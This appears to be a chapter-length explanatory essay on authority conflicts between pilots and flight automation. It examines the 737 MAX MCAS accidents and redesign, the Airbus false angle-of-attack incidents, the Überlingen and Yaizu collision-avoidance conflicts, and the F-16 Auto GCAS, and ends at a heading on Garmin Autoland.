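The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the accident to MCAS alone, giving its repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was a cause but wanted the report to add the crew's "inadequate use of manual electric trim" and management of thrust, according to the aviation news service AIN (2022). It also objected to the description of the MCAS activation as unrecoverable, arguing in comments quoted by FlightGlobal that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the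 procedures that existed at the time. When the Ethiopian report appeared without these comments, the NTSB (2022) published them itself, and the French accident investigation bureau published its own comments.

The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopian investigators rejected a bird strike because they found no physical trace of one, while the NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. The cause matters for judging the aircraft's maintenance and manufacture, but not much for judging MCAS, which should have been able to handle a sensor failure from either cause.

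Another dispute concerned what the Ethiopian pilots could have known. The NTSB pointed out that Boeing had sent MCAS information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. An FAA directive of November 2018 also described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there. A note in the directive said that electric trim *can* be used before that to relieve the column forces, which made a step that was crucial for the Ethiopian crew sound optional.

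The NTSB's positions of 2019 and 2022 are compatible. A crew that trimmed fully, reduced thrust and then cut out the motor would probably have survived, but it was unreasonable to build an aircraft that depends on crews doing this within a minute or two, under a stall warning. One of three crews managed it, with an extra pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are enough to reject the assumption that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. The design faults explain both accidents, and the crew's handling of trim and thrust helps explain why the second was fatal even though its pilots knew about the cutout switches.

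### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in most of the world. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS, and each affects a different part of the conflict.

First, the software now compares the two sensors, and MCAS works only if they agree. False sensor information started both struggles. The sensors differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the new software would have kept MCAS off in both cases.

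Second, MCAS acts only once for each high angle-of-attack event, so it does not start again five seconds after the pilots trim against it. The pilots can take control of the trim and keep it for the rest of the event, which ends the mutual preemption. In Mercier and colleagues' terms, they gain a control guarantee without having to disconnect the motor.

The third change limits how far MCAS can move the tailplane, so the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. They still have to notice the movement, but no longer need to know what caused it or which switch to use.

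The second and third changes would help even if the first failed, for instance if both sensors gave the same wrong reading. If Boeing had made only the first change, the system could still have kept trimming the nose down against the pilots in that case.

### The MAX family in 2026

The FAA certified the two remaining versions of the aircraft in 2026. It approved the smallest, the MAX 7, in August (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026) and the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Vasile expects deliveries of the MAX 10 to begin in 2027 (*FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

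The MAX 10 has two further changes that Congress has required for the whole MAX family. One is an enhanced angle-of-attack system with a synthetic value computed from other flight data. The other is a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The stick shaker ran for most of the Lion Air 610 flight, so the second change directly addresses the overload the NTSB described.

The approval of the MAX 10 triggered two deadlines, set out in the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2025). From October 2027, every new MAX must have both changes to receive its first airworthiness certificate. From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Boeing must pay for the work. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) commits the agency to checking that Boeing provides the instructions in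 time and that US airlines complete the modifications.

Existing aircraft can therefore fly for almost three more years without the extra source of angle-of-attack data. They already have the redesigned MCAS, so they no longer have the fault that caused the accidents.

### Two Airbus flights with false angle-of-attack data

Comparing sensors protects well against one bad reading, but it can fail. On Airbus airliners such as the A330 and A321, computers compare the readings of three angle-of-attack sensors. The pilots' sidestick sends commands to these computers. If the computers calculate that the aircraft is about to stall, they lower the nose and limit what the sidestick can do. On two flights, they did this when there was no danger of a stall.

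On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) explains why the flight control computers could accept a spike even though they compared readings from all three units. When a reading suddenly jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present just as this period ended, they could accept it as real.

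The aircraft pitched down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost 650 feet. The captain pulled his sidestick back at once, but at first the aircraft did not respond. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many because they hit the ceiling. After the second dive, the computers' fault detection put the controls into alternate law, a backup set of rules without this stall protection. The crew flew by hand and landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first dive.

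On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa 1829, an A321, was climbing on a flight from Bilbao to Munich when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same angle, according to the German accident investigation bureau. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. As the aircraft climbed and flew faster, the threshold for the stall protection dropped below the frozen reading. The protection then lowered the nose near 31,000 feet, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute.

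The crew stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet, but the captain had to keep the sidestick well back to hold the aircraft level. After consulting the airline's maintenance staff, the crew switched off part of the air data supply. This put the controls into alternate law, and the aircraft flew normally again. Nobody was hurt. A month later, EASA ordered airlines to tell crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened.

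These conflicts were structured differently from those on the MAX. While the protection was active, it had both preemption and a control guarantee over the elevators. The pilots could command more nose-up, but the computers limited how much they got. There is a wider dispute about whether limits should be this hard. The Lufthansa crew regained full authority only by cutting off the data the computers needed to apply the limit, which is not an obvious step in a descending aircraft. They had time to work it out because they were at 27,000 feet, whereas Lion Air 610 never got much above 5,000 feet.

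The MAX's sensor comparison might also miss a failure like the one in the Lufthansa case, because two vanes frozen at the same angle would agree. A synthetic value could expose the error because it does not come from a vane, but it would need to be independent of whatever had disabled the sensors.

In a more recent Airbus incident, on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in cruise, injuring at least 15 people, and diverted to Tampa. EASA's emergency directive of November 2025 identified a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators as a possible cause, and Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, and the aircraft lost altitude only briefly. Despite its similarity to the earlier cases, this was not an authority conflict, because no protection was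 acting on a false angle of attack and the pilots did not have to fight the automation to regain control.

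## Überlingen, 2002: a collision-avoidance system and a controller give opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. As he finished speaking, a collision-avoidance system in their cockpit instructed them to climb. Unlike the software on the 737 MAX, this system could not move the controls, so the crew had to decide which instruction to follow.

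### How TCAS produces an advisory

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and its direction from the antenna that receives it. Every second it estimates how long the aircraft have until they are closest to each other, which is roughly

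time to closest approach = distance / closing speed.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains the thresholds for TCAS advisories. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

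At Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart when TCAS issued its resolution advisories. They were closing at about 710 knots, so they would cover that distance in 36 seconds. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was about 50 feet lower. TCAS avoids making flight paths cross, so it instructed the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's to climb.

The pilots had to carry out the instruction themselves by disconnecting the autopilot, starting the manoeuvre within five seconds and reaching a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

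### The last fifty seconds

The controller worked in Zurich, which was responsible for this part of German airspace. He was alone at the radar because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the direct telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict coming and tried eleven times to phone him. Meanwhile he was guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency. He told the Tupolev to descend a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated.

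| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Copilot is away from his seat |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend, and TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | Descent continues | Captain has disconnected the autopilot and starts to descend |
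| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | Descent continues |
| 21:35:10 | Descent continues | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Descent continues | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | Descent continues |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

An instructor in the Tupolev's right-hand seat was in command. The copilot, who sat behind the pilots and had no duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second instruction cut the discussion short. Only the copilot commented on the later advisory to increase the climb.

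The BFU could not establish why the instructor followed the controller rather than TCAS. He may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, doubted that an advisory entitled him to disregard a controller, or not known that TCAS would normally give the other crew the complementary instruction. He had also ordered the descent before the advisory came, so following TCAS would have meant reversing a manoeuvre that had just begun.

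The controller did not know about either advisory. TCAS did not transmit them to the ground, and the Boeing's crew could not report theirs at first because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency. By the time they reported it, he had turned his attention back to the Airbus and did not hear them. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent did not appear on it until eight seconds before the collision.

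In Pizziol and colleagues' terms, this was a knowledge conflict. The controller's instructions and the TCAS advisories had the same goal, and either plan could have worked on its own. A Eurocontrol simulation showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their advisories. The controller's plan would also have avoided a collision if the Boeing had stayed level, since the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time their paths crossed. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

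### Rules that pointed both ways

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the standards for national aviation rules, had not made clear which instruction took priority. Its operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO did warn against manoeuvring contrary to an advisory, but in an annex of mainly technical specifications.

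The Tupolev's manual was contradictory too. It described instructions from air traffic control as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

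Under guidance from the European Joint Aviation Authorities, pilots should follow an advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. But the guidance had no legal force for either aircraft, because neither operator was from a member state.

Neither crew had practised in a simulator for a conflict between TCAS and a controller. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator, and their airline knew of no advisory they had experienced in flight. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but without such a conflict.

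The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and the night staffing in Zurich as systemic causes. This division seems fair because, although the crew violated one sentence of their manual, other passages gave them reason to think they were right to descend.

### The warning from Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in the same way. On 31 January 2001, flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing near the city of Yaizu while flight 958, a DC-10, cruised at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller noticed the conflict and meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. His supervisor did not notice the mistake.

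The 747 had just begun to descend when TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The DC-10's crew followed their own advisory to descend. The two aircraft descended towards each other until both crews took evasive action by sight, and the 747 dived beneath the DC-10. The dive injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

Two large airliners nearly collided over Yaizu because one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), an ACAS II Bulletin from the European air traffic management organisation Eurocontrol, puts the vertical separation at 130 feet. Fullbrook (2002), reporting for FlightGlobal, gave the distance as 10 metres (33 feet).

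Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission gave several reasons why the 747's captain kept descending. He had already begun the descent, and he thought the controller had a complete picture of the traffic. He could see the DC-10, and he doubted that his aircraft could climb well at that altitude. He was not aware enough of the danger of manoeuvring against an advisory. His doubts about the climb were probably unfounded, since investigators calculated that the 747 would have reached about 37,800 feet by the closest approach if it had followed the advisory.

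The commission's predecessor made interim proposals in June 2001, which led to plans to show advisories on controllers' radar screens, train controllers better and study how pilots respond to TCAS. The final report, dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen, added a recommendation that ICAO explicitly give advisories priority over controllers' instructions.

### The advisory takes precedence

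ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

The argument for this rule holds even if TCAS makes no better decisions than a controller. TCAS updates its information every second and coordinates both aircraft, while the controller may have an older picture and may be speaking to only one crew. If every crew follows TCAS, their manoeuvres are compatible. A crew that chooses for itself between TCAS and the controller cannot know whether the other crew will make the same choice.

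Eurocontrol has used radar recordings to check whether pilots follow advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who carried out the assessment for the busiest part of European airspace, found that pilots often do not fly them correctly. According to IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, the 12 months of data showed that pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in response to 34%.

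These numbers are alarming, but they do not mean that 62% of crews refused to obey. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment*, a set of Eurocontrol slides from September 2020, also has categories for responses that were too weak and too strong, which presumably account for the remaining 28%.

FlightGlobal reports that compliance with some kinds of advisory improved when the advisory lasted at least 12 seconds, but compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even when allowed a generous margin, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

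Compliance is hard to measure. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes two ways to do so using data from the aircraft's recorders. The strict method compares the vertical speed with the published thresholds. Under the lenient method, pilots who have to change vertical speed a lot also get credit if they are still moving toward the required value. Eurocontrol acknowledged that its study was "not well placed" to determine whether the incorrect responses had made flying less safe.

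The figures also show that a clear rule alone doesn't ensure that pilots fly correctly, but they can't show whether the 2003 rule worked. They include no comparable measurement from before the change, and they don't separate the few cases in which a controller gave a contrary instruction from those in which the pilot was slow or misread the display.

Lack of practice may be part of the explanation. *TCAS RA Survey* examined advisories that pilots had not followed and found that about 5% of the pilots involved reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training covered some of the rarer and more demanding advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

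### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus introduced a function called AP/FD TCAS on the A380 in 2009. When a resolution advisory comes, the autopilot flies the required climb or descent if it is on; otherwise, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly it. 50 Sky Shades' *risks from in flight pilot error persist* attributes the automatic manoeuvre partly to concern that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

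The crew can still disconnect the autopilot and fly differently. In Mercier and colleagues' terms, the pilot keeps the right of preemption, and the autopilot has no control guarantee. The function is therefore less forceful than Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter to keep it from hitting the ground.

The function should help most with slow or imprecise responses, which are common in the Eurocontrol data. The pilot no longer has to disconnect the autopilot, find the right vertical speed and hold it, all within a few seconds of a surprise. This is a good reason to expect better compliance, but the Eurocontrol percentages combine all aircraft, so they cannot show how much the function helps. Measuring that would require comparing similar advisories on aircraft with and without it.

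A system that flies advisories automatically would probably not have saved the Tupolev. The crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch in the same second that the advisory came, because they were already following the controller. The system would then only have displayed the instruction to climb, and the instructor had already decided against climbing. Automatic flying helps more when a crew is willing to follow an advisory but slow than when it has decided not to follow it.

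### Reversing the advisory for the other aircraft

When one crew disobeys TCAS, the system can still resolve the conflict by changing the other crew's instruction. In a reversal, the two aircraft's computers swap their instructions. At Überlingen, a reversal would have instructed the Boeing's crew to climb and the Tupolev's crew, who were already descending, to descend.

Both aircraft had version 7 of TCAS, which could reverse an advisory under four conditions:

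- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory
- at least 4 seconds remained before the predicted collision
- the new directions would separate the aircraft by more than 100 feet, and by more than the old ones
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction.

The advisories came 36 seconds before the collision, so the time limits left about 23 seconds in which the system could reverse them. The altitude condition prevented a reversal because both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and stayed within about 100 feet of each other, so neither was clearly above the other. The designers had deliberately made reversals difficult because frequent changes of direction would undermine pilots' trust in the system.

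Engineers had developed a modification to TCAS, CP 112, before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with it, TCAS reversed the advisories, and the aircraft passed with enough separation as long as the Boeing's crew responded. Improved reversal logic became part of version 7.1, which Europe made compulsory for existing airliners from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. The aircraft in the Japanese incident had an older version that could not reverse an advisory in that situation.

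A reversal works around the disobedient crew's manoeuvre, so nobody has to persuade them to change it. The authority controller in Toulouse similarly adds an operator's unknown destination to the robot's plan. However, a reversal requires enough time and a cooperative crew in the other aircraft. If the disobedient crew changes its mind just as the other crew reverses, the two aircraft could again move in the same direction.

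### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the rules and thresholds of TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer calculates in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, using a model of how the aircraft might move next. A collision has a very high penalty and an alert or a reversal a small one, to balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary advisories. The calculation can also allow for pilots who respond late or not at all.

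Standards for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, date from 2018, and versions for large and small drones also had standards by 2025. Most airliners still carry TCAS. ACAS Xa may issue fewer advisories that crews doubt, but the crew or their autopilot must still carry out the manoeuvre.

### Reasons not to follow

Unnecessary advisories give pilots a reason to distrust the necessary ones. Suppose one aircraft is climbing quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another. Both crews and the controller know that it will level off there, but TCAS only detects the climb and may predict a collision. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examines US encounters between aircraft separated by 500 or 1,000 feet, after some aviation organisations had asked for fewer advisories that seemed unnecessary. Crews cannot always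 tell which advisories are unnecessary. If the other pilot has misheard the altitude, an advisory that looks unnecessary is the last protection against a collision.

TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, so an advisory might direct a crew towards one. Airliners normally carry a single TCAS computer, and at the time of Überlingen they could fly for up to ten days after it failed. Michalski and Drozdowski found aircraft flying every day in the busiest European airspace with TCAS out of service or set to issue only traffic advisories, which left them unable to do their part in a coordinated manoeuvre.

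Pilots sometimes have a good reason to disobey a collision-avoidance advisory. Ground and stall warnings take priority because, for example, descending into a mountain is worse than the collision risk the descent is meant to avoid. Seeing the other aircraft is a more doubtful reason. Under the US regulator's 2001 guidance, crews could disregard an advisory if they had definitely identified the other aircraft by sight and could ensure separation. But Eurocontrol's policy, according to 50 Sky Shades, is that crews should always follow advisories precisely.

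The two cases support Eurocontrol's position. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but at night they had nothing to judge its altitude against. Over Japan, the two crews could see each other in excellent visibility, yet both kept descending until the last moment. At high altitude and closing speeds of hundreds of knots, a pilot can see another aircraft long before being able to judge whether it will pass above or below.

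## Auto GCAS: a fighter that takes control to avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over the controls when a fighter is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Unlike a TCAS advisory, which airline crews can ignore or fly badly, it doesn't depend on the pilot's response. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the system over nearly three decades, and the US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014.

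The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. In a fighter, this can happen when the pilot faints from a hard turn, loses track of which way is up, or is concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that these systems were prone to false alarms, that pilots could misread the warnings, and that the warnings were useless to a pilot who had fainted. A warning also has to come early enough for the pilot to react, and at that point an alert pilot may still have everything under control. An automatic recovery can start later because it doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time.

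### When the recovery starts

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position with an onboard terrain map. AFRL's Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the software builds a two-dimensional profile of the highest points ahead. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

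The test is therefore whether a recovery would still work, not whether the aircraft is currently heading for the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, express the general idea mathematically. Let φ(t; x) be the state the aircraft would reach t seconds after starting the recovery from state x, and let C be the set of states in which it has not hit anything. Then x is safe if

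φ(t; x) is in C for every t ≥ 0.

A simplified calculation shows why the software can't just use a minimum height. If an aircraft diving at speed V and angle γ pulls up at n times the force of gravity, and its speed stays constant, it loses a height of

h = (V²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots and 5 g, the aircraft loses about 1,700 feet in recovering from a 60-degree dive, but only about 50 feet from a 10-degree dive. Rolling upright first takes additional height. A minimum height that was safe for the steep dive would constantly interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

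### Preventing collisions comes third

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and it can't save anyone while it is off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

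The second requirement determines the timing. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. From these results, the researchers decided that a recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would just clear the ground, because pilots would regard an earlier one as a nuisance. In the 60-degree dive above, the aircraft descends almost 900 feet in 1.5 seconds.

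This rule also avoids having to measure the pilot's state, which was difficult with eye trackers. An alert pilot would already have pulled up, so a continued dive is good evidence that the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to respond.

The first requirement covers ways the system itself could cause an accident. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault that makes the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. MCAS on the original 737 MAX, by contrast, kept acting on data from one faulty sensor.

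Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or start one manually. For low flying, they can select a mode with smaller safety buffers and less protection. In Mercier and colleagues' terms, Auto GCAS has the right of preemption but no control guarantee, because the pilot can take control back. The MAX crews and MCAS could also take control from each other, which led to a long struggle. A struggle is much less likely with Auto GCAS, because the pilot normally wants to avoid the ground and the recovery ends as soon as the aircraft is clear of it.

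### The unconscious trainee

On 5 May 2016, a trainee from an allied country was practising air combat over Arizona when he fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was watching from another F-16. The altitudes below come from Hobbs and colleagues, except the last, which is from Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*.

| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Over 17,000 feet | The trainee faints, and the turn becomes a dive |
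| 12,500 feet | O'Sullivan calls "two recover" on the radio |
| 11,000 feet | He calls again, just after a cockpit voice warning of "altitude, altitude" |
| 9,000 feet | He calls a third time, as Auto GCAS starts the recovery |
| About 8,000 feet | The voice warning changes to "pull up" |
| Under 4,400 feet | The aircraft comes out of the dive |

The aircraft fell from 17,000 to 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. In Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the trainee remembered starting the turn and then waking to the word "recover". He was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming and pulled up, but Auto GCAS had already activated. The pilot and the autopilot were now both pulling up, so there was no authority conflict.

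### How good is the record?

O'Sullivan did not know at first whether Auto GCAS or the trainee had recovered the aircraft. The recording of the head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the pilot, showed which it was. Even with a recording, calling a recovery a "save" requires a judgement about what would have happened without Auto GCAS. That judgement is easy when a pilot is unconscious a few seconds from impact, but harder when the pilot is distracted, because a recovery can start up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment and the pilot might have looked up in time. Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin explains alongside its count how it decides which recoveries qualify as saves.

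Thuloweit reported that Auto GCAS had saved four pilots by August 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory later counted ten aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which is undated but was online in December 2025, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin gives the highest and probably the newest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. That count was online in August 2026 but is also undated, and some of the text around it dates from about 2019.

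On these figures, Auto GCAS saved ten aircraft in its first six years and two in the next six. The published counts may be out of date. If they are current, the slowdown could be due to fewer dangerous situations, less flying or chance.

Shapiro reported that the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save ten lives over the remaining service life of the F-16, and the count of saves has already passed that. But both organisations helped to develop the system, and the count doesn't measure how much safer flying has become. Measuring that would require comparing ground collisions per flying hour in equipped and unequipped aircraft.

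According to Shapiro, Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because an analysis of past accidents misled the Air Force. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had not accounted for flying hours. When he included them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. His findings helped to revive the programme.

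The share of aircraft losses caused by ground collisions is less certain than the share of deaths. Lockheed Martin puts it at 26%, while AFRL attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. Lockheed Martin's figure may include aircraft other than the F-16.

AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. This is a design figure; Lyons and colleagues write that the developers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. Auto GCAS has faced too few emergencies in service to confirm that figure. Even if it had succeeded in all 12, a system that worked only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

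Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. This is strong evidence that the system performs the manoeuvre reliably when its sensors and map are working, but it doesn't show how often they will work in a real emergency.

### Crashes it did not prevent

An F-16 that crashed in South Korea in 2023 had Auto GCAS, but a partial electrical failure began 11 seconds after takeoff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the failure disabled Auto GCAS, the inertial navigation system and other systems in less than 30 seconds.

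In December 2023, another F-16 crashed near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the crash to the failure of the combined satellite and inertial navigation unit in bad weather. Auto GCAS needs the same kind of navigation data, so it probably couldn't have helped even if the aircraft had it.

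These cases show the drawback of putting "do no harm" first. A pilot who has lost the instruments in cloud is more likely to become disoriented, and the same fault can remove the protection against disorientation. Letting the system act on bad data would be worse, though, because it could fly a healthy pilot into the ground.

In another accident, in April 2018, a pilot from the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force display team, fainted after going quickly from −2.06 g to 8.56 g. Air Force Times (2018) reports that he was incapacitated for five seconds and started trying to recover about a second before impact. Auto GCAS is meant to prevent this kind of accident, but the crash is evidence against the system only if the aircraft had it and it was switched on.

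### Why the pilot rarely has a competing goal

An unconscious pilot has no goal, and a disoriented or distracted one still wants to stay alive. A disoriented pilot may push the controls the wrong way and appear to oppose the recovery, but that would be a knowledge conflict, because the pilot is mistaken only about where the ground is. At Nagoya, by contrast, landing and going around were both reasonable plans, and the autopilot's programming could not determine which was better.

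The designers also excluded situations in which a pilot has a good reason to be near the ground. Auto GCAS must not act during landings, and the mode with smaller buffers allows very low flying. This leaves a narrow set of cases in which it is safe to assume what the pilot wants. That assumption would not be safe for a system that took control earlier or for a less obvious reason.

### What pilots thought of it

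Before the system entered service, Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. They also trusted the system because they had seen it work and knew its manoeuvre from their own training. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, which may make its behaviour easier to predict.

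The test pilots also liked two arrows on the head-up display, called chevrons, which move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery and meet when the system is about to act. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks because they expect the system to save them. Either habit would reduce the system's benefit.

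For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots after the system entered service. The interviews were part of a wider study, which ran from 2015 to 2018, of what makes pilots trust automation over time. Slides published by the National Academies put its sample at about 500 F-16 pilots. How often pilots switch Auto GCAS off would be a more direct measure of acceptance. In O'Sullivan's squadron, the pre-takeoff checklist includes confirming that it is on. He called it "definitely a valuable system", though he had just watched it save his student.

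### Other fighters and collisions in the air

According to AFRL, the F-35, a newer fighter, received Auto GCAS in 2019. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects the system to eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s. In 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Older F-16s are harder to equip because their flight control computers are analogue and have no software to modify. Taiwan's air force has this problem, and one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, before the air force had installed Auto GCAS. According to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), the United States released new flight software for testing in July, and Taiwan plans to finish the installation by the end of 2028, two years later than first planned.

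Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent, because the other aircraft moves and fighter pilots deliberately train at close range. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, Auto ACAS, chooses among nine escape manoeuvres instead of just one. Auto ICAS, the integrated version, combines it with Auto GCAS so that avoiding another aircraft doesn't send the fighter into the ground.

AFRL tested Auto ICAS successfully in 2017. The aircraft need to exchange their positions and speeds over a fast, encrypted data link, but no suitable link was available for operational use. AFRL planned F-35 flight tests with the United Kingdom for summer 2022 and expected to face the same obstacle afterwards. Weber (2024) describes Auto ICAS as developed but does not report that it has entered service.

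Research has also moved towards smaller interventions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a filter based on control barrier functions to the VISTA, an F-16 used for research. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this kind of filter calculates which commands would keep the aircraft safe and carries out the one closest to the pilot's own, rather than switching control to an autopilot. It leaves the pilot's command unchanged far from danger and, near the limit, changes it only as much as safety requires, so the pilot keeps part of the control throughout.

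## Garmin Autoland, 2025: an automatic landing with two conscious pilots aboard

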